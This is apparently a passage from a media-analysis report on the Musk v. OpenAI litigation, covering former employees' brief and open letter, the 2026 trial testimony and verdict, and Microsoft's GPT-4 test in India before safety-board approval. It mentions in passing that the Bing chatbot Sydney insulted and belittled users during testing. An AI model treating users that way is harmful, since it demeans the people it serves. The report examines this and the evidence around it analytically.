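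She did not find that the former employees were wrong, and she didn't mention Markov or discuss Altman's integrity. She also wasn't especially hard on Musk's side. In the same footnote, she denied OpenAI's request to take judicial notice of some documents from an earlier state court case because they did not help her either.

A defendant who files a motion to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would have no valid legal claim even if everything in the complaint were true. The judge therefore assumes that the plaintiff's plausible factual allegations are true, without requiring proof, and decides whether the law offers a remedy for them. Musk had already alleged that OpenAI promised to remain a nonprofit and broke that promise. The twelve former employees could confirm parts of this story, but they were offering evidence for something the judge was already assuming.

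The former employees' evidence, including their accounts of OpenAI's staff meetings, could not have saved the claims that failed. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract because Musk based it only on a series of emails, which she did not think amounted to a contract. She dismissed his false advertising claim partly because he had helped to write the public statements that he said had misled him. She did not need the former employees' evidence to let his fraud claim go ahead, or his claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract.

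Musk's case was mainly about what OpenAI's founders told him from 2015 onwards, when he was deciding whether to give money. The twelve former employees worked there between 2018 and 2024, so they could mostly describe what OpenAI told its staff when Musk was leaving or had already left. Their accounts might help to show how the company understood its mission, but they are indirect evidence of a promise to Musk.

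The timing of the former employees' brief also mattered. In December 2024 Encode (2024), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, had filed a brief in the same case supporting Musk's request for an injunction. A judge deciding on an injunction has to consider the public interest and how likely each side is to win, so there is more room for an outsider's view of what is at stake. Musk's request had already failed when the former employees filed their brief in April.

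The brief gave journalists plenty of detail about what happened inside OpenAI and people willing to put their names to it, but a judge hearing a motion to dismiss needs legal argument. Disputed facts are usually presented later, through witnesses whom the other side can question, which an amicus brief does not allow. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises, and that question remained unresolved. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she sent the case to a jury in January 2026. Campbell, one of the twelve former employees behind the brief, later testified at the trial.

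### Who reported it

Almost no outlets seem to have reported that the judge refused the former employees' brief. Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) went through her order claim by claim without mentioning the brief. Bloomberg Law had covered the filing, but its report on the ruling, *OpenAI Can't Dodge Musk's Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025), led with the surviving claims. Follow-up reports of the refusal from Reuters, Fortune, CNBC and The Decoder are hard to find.

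The omission is understandable, since the ruling's effect on Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft was much bigger news than two sentences in a footnote. But it was worse for readers of some outlets than others. Goldman and CNBC had both made clear in April that the twelve were asking for permission, and Goldman explained that the judge could consider their arguments only if she accepted the brief, so a careful reader would have known that something was still undecided. Reuters wrote that they had "filed a legal brief", and The Decoder that they had "submitted" one, which made it sound as though the brief was already before the court.

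Even Eugene Volokh, a law professor who had served as the former employees' local counsel, did not mention in his blog post about the ruling that the same order had refused to accept their brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) explains clearly that the judge was asking only whether Musk had plausibly alleged something the law could remedy. It also discloses Volokh's role in "an amicus brief filed by some former OpenAI employees", so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the brief was part of the case.

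### "Not For Private Gain"

By the time of the ruling, some of the twelve had also made their argument in an open letter. On 23 April, less than two weeks after the brief, a group of more than 30 people published Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which they had sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware the week before. These officials supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. They could stop the restructuring even if Musk lost his case.

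Ten of the letter's signers had worked at OpenAI. Five of them, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry, were also among the twelve former employees behind the brief. Lessig signed the letter too. Goldman counted nine former employees in her report for Fortune, leaving out Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and was one of the letter's main authors.

The signers made much the same argument as the brief, but addressed it to officials who could act on it. They asked the attorneys general to question OpenAI about its reasons and ensure that the nonprofit stayed in control. They pointed out that Altman had listed the nonprofit's control among OpenAI's safeguards in his 2023 testimony, and asked what had changed. They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, not to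 raise money for good causes. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

Little of this depended on inside knowledge. The signers quoted OpenAI's founding documents, its announcements and years of interviews with its leaders. When they criticised the company's conduct, including rushed safety tests and the exit agreements, they drew on published reports, as Toner had done before the Senate. The letter is therefore not new evidence for those reports, even though former insiders signed it.

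Musk had almost disappeared from the headlines. Fortune's headline was now *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), and its second half mentioned a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. Twelve days earlier, the same reporter had covered many of the same people making nearly the same case, under a headline that featured Musk's lawsuit and an insult to Altman. The Associated Press opened with former employees asking law enforcement officials to stop the company, and quoted Hedley's worry about who would own and control the technology. NBC DFW, in another copy of a CNBC report, said the group was acting "out of safety concerns".

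The group encouraged this. The Associated Press and CNBC both quoted a statement from Geoffrey Hinton, who signed, saying he was glad that people were trying to make OpenAI keep to its mission without Musk's involvement. The group had good tactical reasons to keep its distance from Musk. Both attorneys general were Democrats, and Musk had become politically toxic to their party, as the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in his newsletter Obsolete. California had also just refused to let Musk sue OpenAI in the state's name, citing his financial interest in a competitor.

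CNBC slightly overstated the separation when it reported, citing Hinton, that the group was not connected to Musk's lawsuit. Half of the group's former OpenAI employees had asked, through their lawyer, to file a brief in the lawsuit, and two signers came from Encode, which had also filed one. The letter cited the former employees' motion in a footnote and quoted an email from Altman that had become public as an exhibit to Musk's complaint. Hedley described the group more accurately to the Associated Press, saying that some signers supported Musk's suit while others were "understandably cynical" because Musk ran a rival company.

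OpenAI answered with an updated version of its earlier statement and again mentioned Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". That had been true of the brief, since Markov worked there, but apparently not of the letter. Goldman printed the statement. After publication, the group pointed out that none of its former OpenAI employees worked at Anthropic, and she added this to the article. The claim was easy to check because every signer had given a name, and the correction undermined OpenAI's suggestion that a rival's staff were behind the complaint.

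OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain judged the result much better than the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The nonprofit can halt the release of a model on safety grounds, and the new company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The attorneys general also required the company to adopt the Charter, including the promise to stop competing and start assisting, but the group noted that this promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these changes, because both attorneys general were already looking into the plan when they received it and other groups were also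 pressing them.

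## Testimony under oath at the 2026 trial

Rosie Campbell, one of the former employees behind the brief that Gonzalez Rogers had refused, testified in the judge's courtroom about a year after that refusal. Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk claimed that they had breached a charitable trust created by his donations and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. The jury heard more than 20 witnesses and received hundreds of exhibits over three weeks, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

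### What a trial adds

Saunders and Toner also testified under oath in the Senate, but OpenAI could not question them there. At a trial, each side's lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses and have a strong incentive to find mistakes. They can also use emails, private notes and earlier sworn statements that a reporter cannot compel anyone to hand over. KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's log of the trial, reports that OpenAI's lawyer challenged Musk's claim, made in a 2023 tweet, that he gave OpenAI $100 million. The lawyer read out a deposition in which Musk put his contribution "in strict monetary terms" at $38 million, and Musk conceded that he had been mistaken.

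Trдial testimony is a limited source of information because each side calls the people most likely to help it, and witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask. Some former insiders appeared only in video depositions recorded before the trial, and jurors saw selected segments. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury to treat depositions like live testimony. She also told them that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

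Press reports quoted Tasha McCauley's testimony differently. McCauley, who had sat on OpenAI's board with Toner, testified by video, and Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quoted her as describing a "culture of lying and culture of deceit". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, later cross-examined Altman, he asked about her accusation of a "toxic culture of lying". Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". The Ringer (2026) then attributed Molo's wording to McCauley. She may have used both phrases, but confirming that would require the transcript.

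### Campbell on OpenAI's safety teams

Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and Musk's lawyers called her to testify on 7 May. She described two long-term safety teams: superalignment and her own, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would end up controlling it. She said the company became less interested in research and more interested in commercial products, according to a Bay City News report from the courtroom that ran in The Mendocino Voice (2026).

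OpenAI eventually dissolved both teams. Campbell said that about half of her team left the company instead of taking other jobs there. She left too, because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Whether dissolving the teams shows that OpenAI was abandoning safety is a matter of judgement, since the company could have given their work to other teams.

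On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily need it. She also testified about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

Two of her answers were awkward for Musk. She testified that she signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She also said Musk's xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

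Campbell's remark about xAI, a competitor, has little bearing on whether OpenAI kept its promises. She was also comparing a company she knew from the inside with one she apparently did not. But her answer hurt the side that had called her, which makes the rest of her testimony more believable, much as Toner's account became more believable in 2024 when she refused to accuse Altman of misleading the Senate.

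### Murati on the safety review

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and, briefly, its interim chief executive after the board fired Altman. She left in 2024 and later founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. The jury watched her deposition on 6 May. Her most serious claim concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review models before release.

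Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through this board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported for The Verge that Murati answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

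Murati had spoken to both Altman and Kwon herself, so her testimony is much stronger evidence than a general complaint that safety came second. If she remembered it correctly, Altman's statement was wrong, but he might have either lied or misunderstood the lawyers. The Verge wrote that Altman "lied to her", which goes further than the answer Peters quotes. Kwon's account could have helped to settle this, but Peters does not report it. In KTVU's account of Altman's testimony, he denied trying to deceive OpenAI's directors and regretted "misunderstandings" with them, but did not address this incident.

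*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) described an exhibit that supported part of Murati's account, a September 2022 document in which she complained to Altman about "constant panic" and shifting priorities. She had therefore objected to his management long before Musk sued or she had her own company. Other exhibits complicated another part of her account. Text messages from the weekend after Altman's firing showed her discussing with him how he might return, and she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding it.

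Field thought these records mostly made Murati's story more confusing. They make it harder to know where her loyalties lay, but they don't contradict her claim about the safety review. She testified that she supported Altman because OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could have believed that Altman had misled her and still thought that removing him overnight would destroy the company.

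### What the board was told

Toner testified that the directors had worried about Altman attributing views to other people in order to get his way. She also said he resisted oversight and manipulated board processes. According to the Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she said that when the board fired him, it was more concerned about his leadership and his relationships with investors than about ChatGPT's safety.

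Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported this and added that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

McCauley made much the same claim as Murati about the lawyers and the safety board, and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Her account may not be independent corroboration, because Toner testified that concerns raised by Murati and Ilya Sutskever had done a good deal to advance the board's own. By some accounts, Field wrote, Murati had also supplied much of the material for the 52-page memo that Sutskever gave the directors. Molo confronted Altman with criticism from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, but some of what Toner and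 McCauley knew had come from Sutskever and Murati.

The accusation had also grown by the time Molo questioned David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him whether a nonprofit should tolerate certain hypothetical conduct. The Mendocino Voice reported that one hypothetical had Altman releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct. The jury had heard the day before that the model Murati described went through review after all, and this may have been the same model. The Mendocino Voice explained that Schizer's opinion depended on Molo proving his facts, but did not mention Murati's evidence.

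### The witnesses for OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, by then OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified for the company on 13 May. He had criticised the June 2024 letter. He described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Musk said he wanted to build AGI quickly, in case someone worse got there first. Achiam told him that this sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

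Under cross-examination, Achiam said his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, which gave him a large financial interest in the company winning. Brockman also described Musk at the 2018 meeting as putting speed ahead of safety, but he was a defendant with a stake of about $30 billion, so he was not neutral either. In any case, what Musk said in 2018 shows little about how OpenAI treated its safety teams six years later.

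Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. His testimony is mostly compatible with Campbell's. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, a few months before Campbell left, so they were largely describing different periods. The work he listed, such as training models to answer properly and monitoring how people use them, also differs from the long-term research her team did. OpenAI could have had 200 safety staff and still have cut the work she thought essential.

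### Which outlets printed the concessions

Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Futurism, 2026) covered Murati's deposition and relied on The Verge for the safety claim. The table compares it with other articles about the former insiders.

| Outlet | Lead | Concession or qualification printed | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|---|
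| Business Insider, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* | Musk's witnesses landed "three solid punches" | Campbell's view of xAI and her reason for backing Altman's return | The model in the safety-board dispute went through review |
| The Mendocino Voice | Three witnesses suggested OpenAI was failing its mission | Campbell's and Schizer's cross-examination | Campbell's view of xAI |
| The Verge (Peters) | Altman lied to Murati about safety standards | The model went through review; Murati criticised the firing | Kwon's version |
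| Futurism (Harrison Dupré) | Murati's "admitting" things under threat of perjury | Musk runs a for-profit AI company | The model went through review; Murati backed Altman's return |
| Khaleej Times | Altman sowed distrust among executives | Murati wanted Altman to stay | The safety-board claim |

Futurism made the most serious omission. Harrison Dupré wrote that Altman had falsely told Murati that lawyers would let the company "leapfrog over certain safety protocols", but left out that the model was reviewed, which The Verge had reported in the article Futurism linked to. Readers could easily conclude that the company had skipped the protocols. The word "admitting" was also odd, because Murati was accusing someone else. Futurism was right to mention perjury, but the threat of prosecuting Murati doesn't show whether Altman had meant to deceive her.

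Khaleej Times, by contrast, printed Murati's support for Altman but left out her most specific accusation, which made the affair look like a quarrel between executives.

KTVU gave its readers a lopsided view of the testimony. Its log has no entries for 6 or 7 May, when the jury heard from Murati and Campbell, but it covers Kolter and Achiam in detail. KTVU reported the accusations mainly through Molo's questions to Altman. It did report Achiam's stake, which readers needed to judge his evidence.

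### Two billionaires and the safety evidence

Much of the coverage was about character. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) described the second week as a beating for both men. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) presented the central question as whether either could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Miller's MLex report, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026), led with the word "jackass", though Achiam was one of several witnesses who had disputed Musk's claims about safety.

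Reporters' emphasis on management style was partly fair to the witnesses. Murati called her own criticism "completely management related", and Toner had said that the board's main concern was Altman's leadership.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety or arguing about it at length. When jurors asked about it, she would not let the lawyers respond. She also barred Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had endorsed the June 2024 letter and was now a paid expert for Musk, from using the word "extinction". Local News Matters reported that she thought the word would be prejudicial. She separately told the lawyers that the trial concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust, not whether AI was dangerous. She still allowed testimony about OpenAI's own reviews and teams,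 presumably because it bore on the company's mission and on Altman's honesty.

An Associated Press report, which SecurityWeek ran as *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, focused on safety, but in the broad sense the judge was trying to exclude. It quoted Musk on superhuman AI and Russell on job losses, discrimination and the race to build AGI. It came out before Campbell testified and did not cover how OpenAI reviewed its models.

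Musk's involvement in the case also changed the questions people asked about safety. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) listed his failed attempt to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial among his setbacks. Under questioning, he then agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem. Comparing the two companies helps readers decide which company's leader to believe, but it doesn't help them find out what OpenAI lost when it closed Campbell's team. None of the articles in the table tried to establish who, if anyone, had taken over that team's work.

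### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its finding, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

Musk had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust. He filed the federal case in August 2024, which put the cut-off at roughly August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, while OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

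The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, which concerned the time limit. They did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety, whether Altman had misled Murati or the board, or whether the company had betrayed its mission. They could have believed everything Campbell, Murati and Toner said and still reached the same verdict, because those witnesses mostly described events from 2022 onwards and said little about what Musk knew before August 2021.

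Before the verdict, the Associated Press wrote in a report on AI's risks that the jury would get to say whether Musk or Altman was "telling the truth". The jury instead found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and most reports were careful to make this clear. Fortune (2026) stated near the top that the jury "did not rule on the merits", and Michigan Public opened with the finding that Musk had waited too long. Law360's first sentence said the jury had cleared OpenAI and its executives of the allegations, which sounds like a finding that they had done nothing wrong, but its second paragraph gave the actual ground. Tabios (2026) wrote in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that jurors had "sided with OpenAI" after a trial that examined its internal communications and restructuring, and mentioned the time limit in the next paragraph.

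None of these reports treated the verdict as a judgment on the former insiders. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, came closest to inviting that reading when he told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". He was talking about Musk, and even about Musk his claim went well beyond what the jurors had decided. The Daily Journal printed his remarks under a headline that contradicted them, alongside Molo's reply that there had been no finding on the alleged breach. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

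## The claim about an unapproved GPT-4 test in India, followed from 2024 to 2026

The jury in Musk's case did not have to decide whether the former insiders' claims about safety were true. One of those claims was that Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI, had approved the model. This claim is easier to check than most because it depends on whether the test used GPT-4 and whether the board reviewed the model beforehand. Microsoft initially denied that GPT-4 was involved and later confirmed that it was.

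The public learned about the test in pieces, over more than three years.

| Date | Who spoke, and on what terms | What was new | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Users, in old posts on a public Microsoft forum | A Bing chatbot had insulted people during tests in India in late 2022 | It had tested a chat feature there since late 2020, based on "earlier models" |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo, on the record, passing on what some employees believed | The model was a new version of GPT-4 that had not had proper testing | The India tests did not use GPT-4 |
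| April 2026 | Hilton, on the record in The New Yorker, alongside documents and other interviews | OpenAI had advised against the test, and a former insider described it by name | It did test GPT-4 in India (it may have admitted this earlier) |
| May 2026 | Campbell, under oath | A sworn account that the test came before the board's evaluation | It had already confirmed the test |

### What was public in February 2023

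Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in February 2023, and people soon got it to produce bizarre and hostile replies. Kevin Roose, who reported Kokotajlo's claim in 2024, wrote about his own disturbing conversations with it.

It then emerged that testers had seen the same behaviour months earlier. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the technology company Nomic, found a complaint on Microsoft's support site about "rude" replies from a chatbot called "Sidney" and shared it with the AI writer Gary Marcus. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* dates the complaint to 23 November 2022. The chatbot had told one user in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer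 service representative on the forum didn't seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later accepted that his team had missed some cases. A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". Futurism updated its story after a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm earlier testing.

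By the end of the month, it was clear that Microsoft had tested a Bing chatbot in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described the November test as public. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that the test also covered Indonesia, which later accounts do not mention.

Readers could not learn which model the testers had been using. Microsoft said in its statement that the testing began in 2020, when GPT-4 did not exist, but did not specify which model it was using by November 2022. It could have switched by then, since it also said that OpenAI had shared a model more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT with it that summer.

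These reports did not raise the question of approval either. In a 2023 policy document, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021. The board was supposed to review models that passed certain capability thresholds before their "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft added that it had used this process for GPT-4. That statement would be true even if the board had reviewed GPT-4 after the India test and before the worldwide launch, though most readers would take it to mean that the review came before any member of the public used the model.

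In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, as Dixit (2023) recounted in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The warning was about Bing's chatbot in general, so it doesn't show what Microsoft tested in India. By mid-2023 a reader could know that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India and that OpenAI was worried about an unreleased GPT-4 in the same product, but it still took someone with inside knowledge to connect the two.

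### Kokotajlo's claim and Microsoft's denial

Kokotajlo linked the India tests to GPT-4 in Roose's New York Times article of 4 June 2024. He spoke on the record, but his information was secondhand. According to the article, as quoted in Platformer, "some employees believed" that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. His denial appears in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a short article on the Indian news site Madhyamam.

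Kokotajlo did not repeat the claim in his own public statement that day, which thezvi reproduces in full, or mention Microsoft or Bing. It was the most specific claim he had made. He complained in the statement that the public had to rely on AI companies to "self-govern", and the claim that one company had bypassed a safety board it ran with another would have been a good example.

A careful reader would probably have believed Microsoft on that day's evidence. Kokotajlo had no document and didn't claim to have seen the test himself, while Shaw spoke for the company that ran Bing and had the records. The 2023 coverage would not have helped much. It confirmed that a test took place, which supported Kokotajlo, but Microsoft's phrase at the time about "earlier models" was consistent with Shaw's account.

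Casey Newton gave weight to the denial when he argued in Platformer that the accusations were thin. His summary of Kokotajlo's claim left out India, which made it hard for readers to connect the claim with the forum complaints from 2022. It also left out the Deployment Safety Board, which turned a fairly precise allegation about a missing approval into a vague one about "proper testing" that would be hard to settle. Sherwood News carried the same passage.

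Newton ended by arguing that people who work for AI companies should be able to say openly what they are seeing.

### When Microsoft changed its answer

Madhyamam reports that after The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation is important because Microsoft had previously denied the claim. However, its date is doubtful because Madhyamam was summarising another publication's work, and it neither quotes the confirmation nor says who gave it.

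People had also been treating the test as fact for some time. Toner cited press reports of it to the Senate in September 2024. By February 2026, Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* was reporting, from another outlet's account, that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India. Neither is an admission by Microsoft, and Toner may have had her own reasons to believe the test happened, since she had been on OpenAI's board. Still, it would be a little odd for her to cite press reports so confidently if they contained only an allegation and a flat denial. The New Yorker may have been recounting an older reversal that Madhyamam took for a new one. The best place to check is the current version of Roose's article, including any note the Times added after publication.

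The date of Microsoft's admission affects who deserves credit for it. If Microsoft reversed itself soon after June 2024, one former employee speaking under his own name was probably enough to make the company recheck its records. If it didn't do so until April 2026, the denial lasted 22 months and it took a major magazine investigation to end it.

### The New Yorker's version

In a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Ronan Farrow wrote that he had spent a year and a half on the investigation. He and Andrew Marantz had reviewed undisclosed internal memos, obtained more than 200 pages of documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Those totals are for a long article about Altman, and they don't show how many of the people or pages had anything to do with India.

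According to Madhyamam's summary, The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint safety board. People in India became the first real users of GPT-4 without being told. No one properly informed OpenAI's own board of directors, which is separate from the safety board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

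Parts of this summary are hard to reconcile. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time, but OpenAI could not have advised against it unless someone there knew Microsoft was planning it. Altman's silence at the meeting is also a fault only if he knew. Madhyamam may have meant the directors by "leadership", which would make the account consistent. Windows Central had already reported that Altman was "in attendance" and did not share the information, which implies that he had it. It is much less certain what Altman knew, and when, than that the test took place.

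Jacob Hilton, who had signed the June 2024 letter, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". The quotation is so short that it could mean either that Microsoft ignored the review process or that OpenAI ignored the breach afterwards. Madhyamam's wording suggests the second, which would be a criticism of Hilton's former employer. In either case, he was now discussing a real incident, whereas his 2024 example of inadequate testing had been hypothetical.

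### Campbell's evidence

Rosie Campbell gave the same account under oath on 7 May 2026, in testimony about OpenAI's shift from research to products. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she cited Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

She had joined OpenAI in 2021, so she was there when the test took place, but the report doesn't explain how she knew about it. She may have heard about it from colleagues, as Kokotajlo apparently had. If so, both accounts could come from the same conversation inside OpenAI, and it would be a mistake to count them as two witnesses. Her sworn testimony added little evidence that the test happened, because Microsoft had already confirmed it. Her testimony was more useful on the missing evaluation, which Microsoft's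 confirmation, as Madhyamam describes it, doesn't cover.

Microsoft was also a defendant, and its lawyers were in the courtroom. Piedmont Exedra reports that one of them, Randall Jackson, cross-examined Musk's nonprofit expert, David Schizer, that same day. The press reports of Campbell's testimony don't mention any challenge to her account of India. This is only weak support for her account, because several of those reports don't mention India at all. Piedmont Exedra and the passage that Slashdot reproduced from *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* included her judgement of OpenAI's priorities but left out the India incident, which Microsoft had confirmed.

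The incident was also an awkward example for Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, because Microsoft ran the test, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Whether it counts against OpenAI depends mainly on whether anyone there objected after learning of the test and whether Altman kept it from the directors.

The India test is easily confused with the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, because both concern the same safety board and came up on the same day of the trial. The model Murati described eventually went through the board, whereas an unreviewed model apparently did reach the public in India. The Business Insider excerpt refers generally to products launched "without the proper safety reviews", so a reader could not tell from that phrase which allegation had better support.

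### Who corrected the denial

Platformer's article still had no correction in July 2026, at least three months after Microsoft's admission and possibly much longer. Newton accurately reported that Microsoft denied the claim on 4 June 2024, but his argument relied on that denial. Readers who find the article today will probably think that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was disproved.

Newsrooms rarely go back to a story like this, because editors correct mistakes when somebody complains, and an accurately quoted denial doesn't look like a mistake. A change on the Times's website also doesn't automatically reach outlets that republished Roose's article, such as the NZ Herald. Madhyamam did print the denial and the admission together, which is what readers needed, though it may have got the date wrong.

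It isn't known why Shaw's denial was wrong, and the evidence does not show that he lied. Spokespeople depend on what colleagues tell them, and someone at Microsoft may have remembered the older models and not known about GPT-4. The episode shows that a firm denial from the company holding the records can be less reliable than a hedged, second-hand claim from a former lab employee.

### A missed review is not proof of danger

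Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in India. There is strong evidence from The New Yorker's investigation and Campbell's sworn testimony that it did so without the safety board's approval, and Kokotajlo had complained about the lack of proper testing two years earlier. Microsoft could not argue that the process came too late, because it had written that the process dated from 2021. It might have argued that a limited trial was not a "first release", but that would be a narrow reading of a rule meant to catch problems before people used a model.

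Nobody has shown that the test was dangerous. The best-known evidence of a problem is the forum complaints from 2022, which may not be about GPT-4. Microsoft had been testing older models in India for two years, and the posts don't identify the model that produced the insults. Rude replies are also much less serious than the risks that most worried the signers of the June 2024 letter.

A review might not have prevented the rudeness. Semafor reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before the February 2023 launch. The chatbot still insulted people in the United States. The India test could have helped if anyone responsible for the launch had been reading the forum, where users had reported the problem about two months earlier.

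The case against Microsoft therefore rests on its process, not on any harm. Piedmont Exedra reported that when Schizer answered the hypothetical question about GPT-4 Turbo at the trial, he added that the conduct would be unacceptable even if the model turned out to be safe. That hypothetical also involved a false statement, which nobody has established in the India case. But his point about reviews applies there too, because Microsoft could not have known that an unreviewed model was safe when it gave the model to the public. None of the accounts of the test includes the number of people involved, the safeguards on the model or whatever the safety board found when it eventually reviewed it, so readers cannot judge from them how large a risk Microsoft took.

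## Dismissed employees who spoke publicly in 2026

Two disputes over why an AI company had dismissed an employee reached the press in 2026, one at Elon Musk's company xAI and the other at OpenAI. Microsoft's records could show whether it had tested GPT-4 in India, but the reason for a dismissal is much harder to establish because it depends on what a few managers were thinking. Neither side is neutral, since the former employee would rather be seen as a critic and the company would rather say that the employee broke its rules.

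People who resign mostly avoid the suspicion that they are getting back at a company that fired them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made news in September 2026, when 100 million people saw his posts warning about AI, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported for Axios on what leaving had cost him.

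### The xAI lawsuit

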